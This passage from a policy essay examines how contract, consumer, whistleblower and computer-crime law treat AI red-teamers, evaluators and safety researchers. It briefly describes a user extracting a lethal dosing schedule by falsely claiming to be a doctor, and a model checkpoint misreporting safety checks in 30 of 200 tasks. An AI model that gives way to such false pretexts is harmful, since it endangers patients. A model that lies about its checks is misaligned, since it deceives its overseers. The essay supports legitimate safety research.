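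A paid red-teamer cannot make this argument about her work contract, because Congress excluded any "employer-employee or independent contractor contract" from the definition of a form contract. Even without the exclusion, she would probably fail, because the company is buying her work and not selling her anything. The exclusion applies only to that contract. If she also has an ordinary subscription, a ban on reviews in the subscription terms would still be void, though her NDA would continue to cover whatever she learned on the job.

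The Act also does not cover organisations such as METR, because they are not individuals. American consumer law therefore protects subscribers most clearly, although their contracts already let them say nearly anything, and does not protect people whose contracts require approval before they publish.

### Reviews that depend on a forbidden test

In the earlier example, a second user got the lethal schedule by falsely claiming to be a doctor and telling the chatbot it must leave out all warnings. He broke the ban on bypassing safeguards and then published an honest account. Whether the federal Act protects him depends mainly on what it means to restrict someone's "ability" to engage in a covered communication.

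Read narrowly, the Act protects the user's article but not his test. A car rental company that forbids racing may refuse to rent again to a customer who races its cars, but he can still publish a review of the brakes. Similarly, OpenAI could close the user's account over the false story but not over the article. This reading fits the law's origins, since the clauses that prompted it openly punished criticism. If the Act instead voided every rule that made testing harder, companies might be unable to limit automated queries or stop customers from taking software apart.

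The broader reading is that a ban on testing restricts a person's ability to publish a performance assessment just as a ban on publication does. Nobody can honestly report how often a chatbot gives lethal advice without measuring it. If the Act covered only publication, a database vendor could preserve the effect of its DeWitt clause by replacing "do not publish benchmarks" with "do not run benchmarks". Congress also protected "performance assessment" and "similar analysis", which usually require some testing, alongside reviews.

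The broader reading is more convincing against OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing than against the bans on bypassing safeguards. A person who checks whether a product's medical advice is safe is assessing its performance, so a ban on safety testing forbids that assessment. A ban on bypassing safeguards has an obvious purpose other than preventing criticism. A court could therefore protect the woman who repeated her honest question ten times but not the man who lied about being a doctor.

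A company might also argue that the man's article is unlawful because he broke a contract to write it. EFF worried about a similar argument over copyright, since the Act's ownership rule covers only reviews that are "otherwise lawful". But the exception to the ban on restricting reviews is for unlawful content, and an accurate account of a conversation does not become unlawful because of how its author obtained it.

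The company's motive could matter more in California, where it is unlawful to penalise a consumer "for making" a protected statement. Suppose two subscribers test the chatbot with the same false story on the same day, and the company closes only the account of the one who publishes an article about it. This would be good evidence that the company was penalising that subscriber for the article. The company might reply that it had noticed only one of the tests, and its internal records could show whether that was true. But a subscriber who has lost an account will rarely know that someone else ran the same test and kept theirs.

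She might also have trouble getting a court to hear her case. Goldman's *Amazon Must Defend “Yelp Law” Claim* mentions a suit against T-Mobile that a judge sent to arbitration, a private procedure that seldom produces a public ruling. Another federal judge dismissed a claim against Paramount because the customers faced no credible threat of enforcement. In the post's main case, however, a judge in 2024 refused to dismiss a claim over Amazon's ban on using its trademarks to disparage it, because the terms were ambiguous. Goldman thought the judge had misread an ordinary trademark rule.

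These cases concerned shops, a phone company and other ordinary businesses, and the disputed clauses restricted what customers could say or post. They would offer little guidance to a court ruling on a chatbot developer's ban on testing.

European and British courts could ask directly whether the testing ban was fair, without choosing between the two readings. A ban on bypassing safeguards would probably pass that test, since it protects other people from harm. OpenAI would find it harder to defend an undefined ban on all unsolicited safety testing against a private user who had only repeated a question about her own medicine. A researcher who tests chatbots for a living probably could not challenge the ban on this ground, because she would not count as a consumer.

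## Whistleblower law and reports to regulators

The Consumer Review Fairness Act does not cover paid testers' contracts, but whistleblower laws can override an NDA. Most do so only when a person reports the information to an authority, and several protect only a company's own employees.

Someone who finds a danger could tell a regulator, which can investigate while keeping the details secret. She could also tell another outside body, such as an evaluator or a rival developer whose model has the same flaw, or she could tell the public. Whistleblower laws protect reports to regulators best, rarely protect publication, and contain almost nothing about evaluators.

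| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To an authority | To an evaluator | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Yes, but without protection from retaliation | No | No |
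| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some individual contractors | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Yes | No | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Yes, in confidence | Perhaps, as a go-between | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | Yes, to the SEC | No | No |
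| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Only if the company uses it as a reporting channel | Under strict conditions |

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It says a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does. The term covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which fits a safety researcher at OpenAI but probably not an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence. Outside red-teamers and evaluators are not the developer's employees, so these protections do not cover them.

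*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The legislature had broader wording available in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition would probably not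 cover a chatbot that sent lethal dosing schedules to a thousand patients.

An employee can avoid that high threshold by reporting a breach of the law's other duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who knows the company skipped a promised test can report that without having to predict a disaster.

The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The chapter doesn't define "federal authority". CAISI, the American testing body, plausibly counts, but the British AI Security Institute does not.

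If the company dismisses an employee who made such a report, she has to show only that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because she can rarely prove what her managers were thinking. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of these reports, anonymised and without trade secrets, so the public will learn much less from them than the attorney general does.

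An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included whistleblower protections for employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The evaluator in the earlier example, who found a checkpoint lying about safety checks in 30 of 200 tasks, could report her finding this way. But deception counts as a critical safety incident only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls,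 outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Her finding came from a test, so the office might never review her report, and OpenAI could still sue her for breach of contract.

New York's general whistleblower law is more useful to some testers. *New York Governor Signs Whistleblower Legislation* (Popovich, 2021) describes the amendment that extended the law to former employees. The amendment also added individual contractors. The law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when the employer has broken no rule. A freelance red-teamer in Brooklyn may therefore have protection she would lack in San Francisco, though she must usually try to warn the company before going to a public body. The law helps METR's staff less because it restrains employers, and their employer is METR.

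### Trade secrets and the SEC

Two federal rules protect "individuals" rather than just employees. The older is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Since 2011 it has forbidden anyone to impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce an NDA.

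The SEC has applied this rule to agreements with clients as well as employees, and to privately held companies. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlement agreements that discouraged its clients from contacting the agency. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, for making departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. An AI developer is therefore not exempt just because it is privately held or because the person it silenced was a customer or an evaluator.

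But the report must concern a possible securities violation, and a dangerous model is not in itself one. The evaluator would have a plausible report if OpenAI had told investors that its unreleased model never misreported safety checks. If OpenAI had told them nothing about this, she would struggle to explain what the SEC should investigate.

In July 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint under this rule about OpenAI's own agreements. They alleged in a letter to the SEC's chair that the company had required employees to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also objected to non-disparagement clauses with no exception for the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

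*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Rule 21F-17 would not have protected that letter, because they addressed it to the public.

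Under the other federal rule, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in the confidentiality agreements they give to employees and individual contractors. A company that leaves it out cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor in a federal trade secret case.

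The immunity may be most useful for letting a tester show her evidence to a lawyer before deciding what to do. It has a serious gap because it covers liability under "trade secret law" but doesn't clearly stop a company from suing for breach of the NDA instead. It also doesn't entitle anyone to get a job back or to have access to the next model.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

European law gives outsiders more protection. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people, volunteers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects connected organisations, so a company could be retaliating unlawfully if it cancelled an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's researchers had reported a breach. No contract can waive these rights. An ordinary subscriber gets no protection, because she did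 not learn of the breach through her work.

The EU's AI Act has applied the directive to infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. The Act requires developers of these models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, so a contractor could tell the office if a developer had failed to do either. To be protected, she must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach, though she may turn out to be mistaken.

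The directive also protects some public disclosures. A person may publish if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in more difficult cases. She may publish at once if she reasonably believes the breach may create an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to the authority would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

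The main difficulty for the evaluator with the lying checkpoint is finding a breach of the law. A model can behave alarmingly while its developer complies with the law, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Member states also implement the directive through their own laws, which are unlikely to help a researcher in Berkeley with an American contract. Those laws would be much more useful to an evaluator in Berlin testing a model already on sale there.

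### Bills before Congress

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresees the attack on Hugging Face and warns the government beforehand. Because the danger doesn't yet violate any law, it is unclear whether anything would protect her from being fired.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect employees from retaliation for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, a far lower threshold than California's 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version adds contractors, so it could cover a paid red-teamer. It would less clearly cover evaluators who work without pay, as METR does.

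The proposal was still pending in August. In mid-September a coalition urged senators to require independent audits of AI models, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The coalition mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved Congress's attention, outside its minimum demands. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, and negotiators drop many amendments before then.

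By early December Congress also had three major frontier AI bills before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Those powers would not release an outside tester from an NDA, and a regulator that can order its own tests would still depend on someone telling it that an earlier checkpoint behaved worse.

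The bills could help indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and an employee who confided in one of them would presumably be reporting to a "federal authority" under SB 53. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act in July was meant to set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A uniform standard might have displaced California's whistleblower section without replacing it.

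### When courts refuse to enforce silence

A tester who is not protected by any of these laws can still invoke an old rule of contract law, under which courts may refuse to enforce a promise that harms the public. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a promise is unenforceable if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges look for such a policy mainly in statutes and earlier decisions, and they consider how much the contract would undermine the policy and what the parties were entitled to expect.

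In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun*, a surveying company was in a position similar to an evaluator's. The owners of an oil well hired Sperry-Sun to survey the well's direction, and the company promised to keep the result confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land. Sperry-Sun told the neighbour, and the owners sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled for Sperry-Sun because public policy favours the disclosure of crime.

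The hired tester won even though it broke its promise by telling a private party rather than an authority. But that case involved a recognised wrong, draining a neighbour's oil, and the neighbour was the victim. A model that gives false information about its safety checks may not have broken any law or hurt anyone yet.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), by contrast, the appeals court that covers California ruled against a whistleblower. Mary Cafasso, who suspected her employer of defrauding the government, had copied about 11 gigabytes of its files, and the court upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether public policy might excuse such a breach, but said a whistleblower would have to justify taking the particular documents. An evaluator would therefore be safer disclosing one failure rate than a folder of transcripts, and safer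 sending it to the attorney general than to a newspaper.

A tester cannot know in advance how a judge will strike this balance. She has to break the contract to find out, and may spend a great deal on lawyers even if she wins. In the meantime, when a warning would be most useful, the company can ask for an injunction against disclosure. If the contract requires arbitration, a win may set no precedent for other testers.

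### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. These laws barely address what happens when an employee confides in an evaluator, a question the dismissals raise.

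Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently. METR published its report in late August, about a month before the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

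Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a joint letter described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

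OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It has not said publicly what anyone shared.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still share information with it without permission, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI may have good reasons for refusing to publish details about former staff, but without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the rules were clear or how serious the breaches were. The claim that all three lost their jobs over METR is weaker than the headlines suggest, since the reason Wang reports is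 unrelated to METR.

SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure to METR, even one about a catastrophic risk. Korbak's work on the investigation suggests that he was a covered employee, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. He would have a better claim if he had raised the same danger with a manager and could show that doing so contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to meet the demanding standard of proof. The published accounts don't establish that he made such a report.

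The other statutes don't fit any better. Rule 21F-17 protects contact with the SEC. Trade secret immunity covers disclosures made "directly or indirectly" to an official, so an employee who asked METR to pass a secret to the attorney general might qualify, but METR was doing a review for OpenAI. The EU directive would protect a worker who reported a breach to an outside organisation appointed to run the company's internal reporting channel, but an ordinary evaluation contract doesn't make that appointment.

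A less certain possibility is a suit under California case law, which lets employees sue over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy found in a statute, constitution or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's supreme court let an inspector base such a claim on federal aviation rules after his employer dismissed him for complaining that it shipped defective aircraft parts. A safety researcher could argue that SB 53 creates a similar policy favouring candour with evaluators, because it requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI could answer that Green complained to his own managers, and that the legislature left evaluators off its list of people to whom AI employees may report. I think OpenAI would have the stronger argument if the disclosure broke a clear rule, and the researcher would if the company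 had told him to answer METR's questions.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. OpenAI continued working with METR and named it among its embedded evaluators in November. Critics of those pilots complain about the limits on access. An employee who speaks to an embedded evaluator without approval has no clearer legal protection than Korbak had.

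More employees will soon face this problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired on the government's orders is still not a public authority, so SB 53 would not cover what employees tell it. California could change that by adding evaluators hired by the developer to the list of permitted recipients. Companies would object that employees could then hand over any secret they liked, but the evaluators would already be under an NDA, and employees would still need reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a serious danger or a breach of the law.

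## Research access and promises not to punish researchers

Whistleblower laws mostly help people who found evidence through their jobs. Independent researchers have to produce their own evidence, often by doing things the terms of service forbid, and those laws don't stop developers from closing their accounts. Since 2024, researchers have asked AI developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research that stays within stated limits.

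### The 2024 proposal

In computer security, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who look for bugs and report them properly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending that promise to research on any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for making a weapon. One of the paper's 23 authors is Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned.

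"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven fully protected research into how a model behaves. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation for an enforcement decision. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. The authors withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous.

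Their evidence that these policies discourage research came from conversations among themselves and with colleagues. Some researchers chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or shared their findings only with friends. The paper acknowledges that its sample left out anyone who had given up on such research, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. It is therefore better evidence of what developers could do to researchers than of how often they did it.

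The proposal has two parts, because a researcher can lose her account without being sued. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would also make it known that she had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise her account, offer an appeal if it did, and restore the account if it found she was a genuine researcher. It would also promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

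In return, the researcher would test only the systems the policy covers and avoid disrupting the service. She would report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" says the most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that power in 2024. A researcher can hardly rely on a promise that the company can withdraw after she publishes by deciding she acted in bad faith.

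The man in the earlier example, who got the lethal dosing schedule by pretending to be a doctor, would benefit considerably from this proposal. He could publish the false story he told the chatbot without giving the company grounds to close his account. But he would have to wait up to 90 days, while his subscriber terms let him post the conversation immediately. That is a long time to wait when patients are at risk, and a sensible policy would let him publish a warning early and hold back only the prompt.

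### What the developers promise now

Before the paper came out, OpenAI saw an early draft and added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, though the authors still found the scope ambiguous. Ambiguity remained when Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, assessed OpenAI for its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The report quotes OpenAI's promise not to take legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow its bug bounty policy. The assessors could not tell whether that promise covered problems with a model's behaviour, because the policy's section on such problems partly contradicted its list of permitted targets.

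In March, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some discoveries that OpenAI's terms otherwise discourage. These include ways to evade an account ban and answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, a subject over which OpenAI sent warnings to o1 users. If a researcher tricks an AI agent into leaking someone's files, the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A lethal dosing schedule that appears in one conversation out of fifty leads to harm, but OpenAI may have no discrete way to fix it, so it might not qualify. OpenAI does not promise in the announcement that it won't sue researchers or suspend their accounts.

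Under Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, the company alone still decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines, and will then take no legal action. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, so its safe harbour does not clearly cover people who report them.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Under its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would interfere with it. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypasses its technical protections. The statement covers safety research because it applies to any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome",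 which would include bad medical advice.

The statement does not let the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which addresses the main objection to Anthropic's wording. It doesn't mention account suspensions, though a researcher exempt from a rule could reasonably argue that she hasn't broken it. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May policy, the field for whether the company has adopted the AI statement is blank.

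The table gives the latest evidence for each developer. The entries from 2024 may be out of date.

| Developer | Date | Promise | Does it cover safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | No legal action against people who try in good faith to follow the bounty policy | Unclear |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | No legal action over good-faith work on vulnerabilities, as Anthropic alone determines | Not clearly; jailbreaks and harmful answers are outside the bounty |
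| Google | March 2024 | No safe harbour for research on its models | No |
| Meta | March 2024 | Safe harbour for security and privacy flaws in its Llama 2 model, at Meta's discretion | No |
| Cohere | March 2024 | Permission to attack the model if the researcher reports any forbidden output | Yes, but with no promise about lawsuits |
| Inflection and Midjourney | March 2024 | None | No |

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer policies do not change that conclusion.

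Without such protection, researchers have to guess what a developer will tolerate. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found large differences in how strict and specific the rules were. OpenAI, for example, forbids using its models to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personal traits. This rule protects people from a notorious misuse of AI, but a criminologist testing whether ChatGPT makes racist predictions of this kind has to ask it for some. To compare models from several companies, the criminologist would need to run the same experiment under each company's rules.

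### Computer-crime and copyright law

A developer can waive its own contract terms, but it can't protect a researcher from prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, allows both lawsuits and criminal charges against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Lying to a chatbot from one's own paid account therefore seems unlikely to be a crime, although the Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. Opening another account after a ban is riskier because the company has withdrawn its permission.

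AI developers have already accused people who test their models of hacking. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's response to the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. The dispute was between two companies and no researcher was being sued, but the newspaper had done roughly what researchers do when they try to make a model repeat its training data.

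In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. This helps someone who shows that an AI agent leaks private files. Whether it helps someone who shows that a chatbot recommends lethal doses is less clear, because that involves no security failure. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* discusses HackerOne's new safe harbour in the context of that policy, but a private framework cannot extend the department's definition to safety research.

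Some tests can be crimes whatever their purpose. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain images is illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red-teaming. They suggest that legislatures may have to pass laws to protect researchers in such cases, since only governments can offer that protection.

Copyright law adds a different risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had measures like DVD encryption in mind. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot's filters control access to copyrighted software or text and that a jailbreak circumvents them, but it is far from clear a court would agree.

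The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions to this ban every three years. In 2023 a petitioner asked for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and supporters broadened the request to other research on whether AI is trustworthy. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it in October 2024 on the office's advice. The office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not remove those difficulties. That reasoning is fair for account bans, but the refusal leaves researchers depending on the companies' promises, since a separate exemption for security research does not clearly cover a model's harmful answers. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

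### Access by permission

Developers also run programmes that give selected researchers free or cheaper access. Grants of credits help because asking a model thousands of questions can cost more than a small university group can afford. But the company chooses the recipients and can close the programme. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. They also say that applicants without connections sometimes never heard back.

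*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public pages of ten academic programmes run by developers, universities and public bodies, as they stood on 19 September. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and at least five did not specify who was liable for how that access was used. These gaps matter to someone who has to retest a model months later.

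Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, also described an award that needed a US university's approval. The provider had granted a research group 25 seats, but university policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after Lavinda submitted the request, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. The case shows that researchers may need permission from others besides the developer, though a single case cannot show how common such delays are.

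Social media research shows the risk of depending on a company's goodwill for access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recounts how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used widely, and how X eliminated its affordable academic options. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. Some researchers also collect public posts with automated tools, and they may be less willing to publish findings from those posts if they fear losing official access.

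AI companies have even more control over research access than social media companies did. Anyone can read a public post, but a chatbot's answers appear only in the conversation of the person who asked, and asking usually requires an account.

### Access by right under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with some researchers. A company can't refuse access just because it dislikes a researcher's project.

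Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply for internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to public health, or to judge whether the company's measures against those risks work. The regulator in the country where the company has its European base vets the researchers and sends the request to the company. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge, which is almost the reverse of a contract that requires permission to publish. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides.

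Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service. It doesn't require the same vetting and is open to researchers at non-profit groups as well as universities.

The European Commission enforced these rights in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. Part of the case concerned misleading account badges and a poor archive of advertisements. The Commission also found that X broke the law by prohibiting eligible researchers, in its terms of service, from collecting public data themselves, and by putting unnecessary barriers in its application process. The case took about two years, longer than a researcher with a one-year grant could have waited.

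On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This made it the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use ChatGPT as a chatbot that doesn't necessarily search the web. Whether the law covers those conversations is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that argument fails, researchers may be able to study medical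 advice ChatGPT found online but not advice it composed without searching, and a patient may not notice the difference.

From January, a pharmacologist in Lyon who wants to know how often ChatGPT recommends dangerous doses could apply under Article 40(4) for OpenAI's records of medical searches and its tests of the answers. She could learn far more from these than from asking ChatGPT the same question a thousand times, because she would see what real patients had asked. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

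The Act would help her less if she wanted to attack the medical filter herself. Article 40 gives her a right to data, but it does not require OpenAI to keep her account open if she jailbreaks the model. The right to public data also fits chatbots poorly. A lawyer would have to argue that an answer is publicly accessible because anyone could have asked for it, and nobody yet knows whether regulators will accept that argument.

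### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the safe harbour that researchers proposed. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

In that chapter, companies promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models once those models are on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company doesn't have to provide this access if the model is as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and may not retaliate against them for their tests or for publishing the findings, whether by legal action or by technical means, which would cover closing an account.

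The evaluators have duties much like those in the 2024 proposal. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy. Under that policy, the company may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

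This promise is much better than those in the companies' bounties because it covers safety research, accounts and publication together. It is also hard to reconcile with the approval clause in OpenAI's supplier contract. An evaluator admitted under the code could fairly ask OpenAI to waive that clause for a released model, but she could not rely on this part of the code for an unreleased checkpoint. Because she is not a party to the code, she would probably have to complain to the EU's AI Office instead of suing.

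The code also lets the company choose the evaluators. It does not protect researchers the company has not chosen, or ordinary users who find a fault by accident.

### Malicious users who claim to be researchers

One objection to a broad safe harbour is that people who want to misuse a model would claim to be researchers. If a user repeatedly asks how to grow a dangerous virus, the company has good reason to close the account.

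Longpre and colleagues answer that researchers could register before testing by submitting a form with their names, institution, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. When the company's systems flagged an account, its staff would look for a matching form. If there wasn't one, they could suspend the account as they do now. Otherwise, they would check whether the institution was genuine, whether the requests matched the plan and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules.

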